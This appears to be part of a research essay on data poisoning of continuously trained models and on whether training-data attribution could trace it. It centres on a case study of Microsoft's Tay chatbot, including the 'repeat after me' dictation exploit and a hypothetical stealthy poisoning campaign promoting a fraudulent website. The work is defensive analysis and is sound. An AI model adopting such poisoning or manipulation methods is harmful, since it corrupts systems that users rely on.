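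A simple case shows why adapting helps an attacker only up to a point. Suppose the model estimates an average by moving a little towards each new number, and 1% of the numbers come from an attacker who can submit values up to 10 away from the true average. No strategy can shift the estimate by more than 0.1 on average in the long run. Halving the attacker's share halves that limit, so a cap on each account would also lower it if the cap reduced the share of poisoned records.

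Bose and colleagues use the bound to choose settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Stronger protection can reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, so they balance protection against accuracy. In image tests with 1% to 5% poisoned data, every attack they tried did less harm than the bound. They also applied the method to a reward model for language-model answers and found that poorly chosen settings made it much more vulnerable.

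That reward model was linear. It multiplied a fixed set of features from an existing language model by adjustable weights and added up the results. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* presents the framework as a way to protect reward models in reinforcement learning, but the paper leaves deep learning to future work, so nobody could yet use the framework to certify a model like Composer.

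### After the incident or before every update

The best argument for using attribution only after an incident is that the alarm identifies the behavior to trace, and a rollback protects users during the search. Waiting may also make the scores more accurate. In the LunarLander simulation, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful after one round of training but helped over several. A filter that scored each batch immediately would have removed them.

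While the trace is still running, an operator could resume training from the clean checkpoint, using only feedback from long-established accounts. This would exclude new users' feedback for a while, and an attacker might own some old accounts, but it would allow days for the investigation.

The best argument for screening every batch is that a rollback can't remove insecure code that users have already accepted. If poisoning doubled the rate of `verify=False` in Cursor's Tab from one in 10,000 requests to two, users would see about 8,300 more insecure suggestions in five hours. Screening could also catch attacks that never set off an alarm, and it would build a history of scores for each account, which might expose someone who adds a little poison to every cycle.

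For most behaviours, the case for waiting is stronger, because an operator can't screen for a problem it hasn't thought of. It makes sense to screen for a few serious, irreversible harms that the operator can specify in advance, and to remove the highest-scoring records automatically.

It is hard to tell what companies do in practice. Jackson and colleagues describe test suites, monitoring and comparisons on live users in Cursor's loop, but don't mention attribution. ByteDance's paper on Monolith doesn't mention it either. Both companies may still use attribution without saying so, since publishing the details of a defence would help attackers avoid it.

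## Would attribution have saved Tay?

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American on Twitter and several messaging apps. About 16 hours later, the company switched it off because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay may be a poor test of whether attribution is fast enough, because attribution can only trace what a model learned in training, and many of Tay's worst posts probably didn't come from training on users' messages.

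### Tay's sixteen hours

Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts Tay's first tweet at 8:14 am. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on the /pol/ board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling. Users almost immediately began sharing screenshots of the replies they had provoked, and the thread drew 315 responses. The time of the first abusive post is unclear. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted, wrote that it "only took them hours" to ruin the chatbot.

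Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Tay signed off shortly after midnight. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, or about 100 a minute, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). The deletions continued after the shutdown. One offensive tweet disappeared on Thursday morning while The Washington Post's reporter was writing about it.

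Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". On Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, "Learning from Tay's introduction", and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. The account came back by mistake on March 30, sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them the same sentence, and went offline again. Microsoft never relaunched it. Months later, the company released a successor, Zo, designed to shut down conversations about politics and religion (IEEE Spectrum, *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation*, 2019).

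### What Tay learned from its users

Microsoft never published how Tay learned. Lee blamed a "critical oversight" but, The Washington Post noted, didn't say what Microsoft had overlooked. Three years later, New America complained that Microsoft had identified the training material only as "public data". Professional comedians had also written some of the training material.

The best-documented cause of Tay's abusive posts is its built-in "repeat after me" command. A user typed the phrase, Tay agreed, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer reports that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause of the objectionable ones was "almost always dictation". He published only a small sample, which he says wasn't random. Users also exploited another built-in feature, which circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. BuzzFeed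 News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows that someone tried this with a picture of Hitler.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, argued in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that Tay's "repeat after me" command was left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that follows hand-written rules. One version of ALICE did have a rule for "repeat after me", but it made the chatbot tell the user to stop playing word games. In a public demonstration of ALICE, the phrase produced only three dots, although "repeat this" did make the chatbot repeat the user's text. This evidence shows that chatbots of the period had such rules, but it is suggestive at best that Tay used ALICE's.

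Tay produced other offensive posts that no user had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. The reply could just as easily have come from the public data that Microsoft used before launch, and Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* blames the training data for the worst tweets that weren't repetitions.

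Microsoft's descriptions don't settle whether one user's messages changed Tay's replies to others. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, told BuzzFeed News before the launch that "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". But Tay's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), said this would make the experience "more personalized for you". So Tay may have kept information about each user without changing its replies to anyone else. Know Your Meme says that Tay did start raising the trolls' subjects with people who hadn't mentioned them, but gives no examples.

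Much of the surviving evidence is also poor. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that Microsoft had deleted the offensive tweets and that many survived only as screenshots. According to Ottenheimer, attackers captured just the last step of the exchange, which left out the command and made Tay's reply look spontaneous.

The table shows what a trace could have found under each explanation.

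| Where the abusive reply came from | What attribution could find | A simpler check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user dictated it | Nothing | Read the preceding tweet |
| Tay had the material before launch | Public text or a comedian's line, but no attacker | Put the same question to the launch version |
| Tay stored users' phrases and reused them | Probably the right user | Search the log for the phrase |
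| Training on conversations changed the model's weights | The conversations that contributed most | None as direct |

The first row is the dangerous one because a trace would produce a ranking anyway. If engineers used a dictated slogan as the target, the highest scores might go to people who had discussed the same subject with Tay, including those arguing against the slogan. The slogan's first appearance would have no training record behind it, but if Tay trained on its own conversations, that exchange would become a record and could make Tay repeat the slogan to other people.

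Microsoft's staff may also have added some replies by hand. Tay at first seemed to support Gamergate, a campaign that had targeted Quinn and other women in video games, but then began sending almost identical messages against it. The Washington Post took this as a sign that the team had intervened. If so, gradients would explain those messages no better than they explain the dictated ones.

### If Tay learned continuously

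To test attribution, we have to assume that Tay was a language model that trained on its conversations, as in the last row of the table. We also have to give Microsoft tools it didn't have, since Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions came out a year after Tay.

The first possibility is that Tay updated its weights after every exchange. Microsoft would then have had no release to hold back, so it would have had to score each exchange before training on it. At 100 tweets a minute, it would have had 0.6 seconds for each. If the time that Heo and colleagues measured for a 32-billion-weight model falls in proportion to a record's length, a 50-token exchange would take about 0.025 seconds to score. At that speed, one GPU could have scored all of Tay's public conversations and been idle 96% of the time.

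Human reviewers couldn't have kept up as easily. At thirty seconds per exchange, reading everything would have required 50 reviewers working without a break. If the filter flagged 1% of exchanges, one person could have read them in half their time, but during the attack the flagged share would have been much higher. At 20%, Microsoft would have needed ten reviewers, and each would have had to decide within seconds to avoid delaying training.

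The practical choice would have been to drop flagged exchanges automatically. This would have been fairly safe, since Tay would have lost little by not learning from a few thousand harmless conversations. It would not have prevented dictation, which works without training.

### If Tay had updated every five hours

If Microsoft had updated Tay at Cursor's fastest published interval, Tay would have received three updates before the shutdown. The table assumes that all of Know Your Meme's times are Eastern, and that Microsoft would have collected conversations for the first half of each cycle and used the second half for training and testing.

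| Update | Conversations collected | Deployed | Overlap with the 4chan campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 8:14 to 10:44 am | 1:14 pm | None |
| Second | 1:14 to 3:44 pm | 6:14 pm | The last 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Third | 6:14 to 8:44 pm | 11:14 pm | All of it |

Screening had to stop the second update. Its batch would have held about 15,000 exchanges, and one GPU could have scored them in six minutes. If a tenth of them were flagged, ten reviewers would have finished reading at about 5:05, more than an hour before deployment. Without screening, users would have had the poisoned checkpoint for nearly six hours. A one-day holding period would have kept the entire attack out of the model without any attribution.

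All this depends on having chosen the right target before the launch. Reports disagree about how well Microsoft had prepared. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* concluded that Tay's vocabulary had no filters, but Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that there were some for vulgarity. New America mentions prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after New York police put him in a chokehold in 2014. A company that had thought about vulgarity and police violence would probably have included abusive language among its targets. But BuzzFeed News notes that Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan without such trouble, which may have made the risk seem small.

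Even a sensible target could have missed some of the worst replies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered with four ordinary words, "It was made up". If Microsoft had built its target from slurs and insults, the conversations that taught Tay this answer might have received low scores, because they would have changed the probability of other words. Somebody would have had to think of adding Holocaust denial to the target.

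A filter on Tay's outgoing messages would have had the same blind spot, but it would have been the better defence against everything else because it blocks an offensive tweet wherever the words came from. That includes slurs that users dictated to Tay, which attribution couldn't have stopped.

### From the alarm to the shutdown

Tay's attackers exposed the attack themselves by posting screenshots. Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the staff first noticed, but they were deleting tweets for hours before the shutdown. By 4 pm, Tay had had about 47,000 exchanges. Computing gradients for all of them would have taken one GPU about 19 minutes, and searching the stored gradients would have taken seconds. If the staff understood the problem by 4 pm, Microsoft could have had a ranked list of conversations before 4:30 pm, more than seven hours before Tay stopped running at midnight.

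The speed of the response therefore depended on when Microsoft decided to switch Tay off. An earlier explanation of the problem might have hastened that decision, but the quickest way to find one was to read a few threads. Ottenheimer says anyone who looked could see that the objectionable statements began with the same command. Microsoft could then have disabled the command and watched whether the abuse continued, which would also have shown how much of it Tay had learned.

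Microsoft also didn't need attribution to find most of the users responsible, because their prompts were public. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reports that Microsoft blocked the users who had provoked offensive tweets. That method works when users tell Tay exactly what to say, but not when Tay has learned the behaviour from earlier conversations, because the last user to speak may only have asked whether a comedian is an atheist. Attribution could then have spared that user and identified the users whose conversations had produced the answer.

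Rolling back wouldn't have been enough on its own. Restoring the launch version at 4 pm would have erased whatever Tay had learned, but the same users could still have dictated tweets to it with the "repeat after me" command. Switching Tay off stopped both the dictation and the learning at once, and Microsoft didn't need to know which was responsible for the offensive tweets. After that, attribution only had to finish before a relaunch, which never happened.

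### An easy attack to detect

Tay's attackers wanted an audience, which makes the case much easier than most poisoning. It is also easier statistically. If a tenth of the 96,000 exchanges were malicious, and attribution had the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as in the Composer example, it would flag about 9,500 exchanges. Of those, 91% would be malicious, compared with 1.8% for Composer.

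The large number of attackers would have made part of attribution harder, because grouping linked accounts doesn't work on a crowd of strangers. BuzzFeed News describes people noticing that Tay would post almost anything and joining in. This difficulty hardly mattered, though, since the attackers made no effort to hide.

A quieter attacker could have had 100 friendly conversations with Tay in the same 16 hours, teaching it to recommend a fraudulent website. If Microsoft had thought to make the website an attribution target, attribution with the same error rates would have flagged 90 of those conversations along with 959 honest exchanges. Nobody would have posted screenshots, so Tay might still have been running the next morning.
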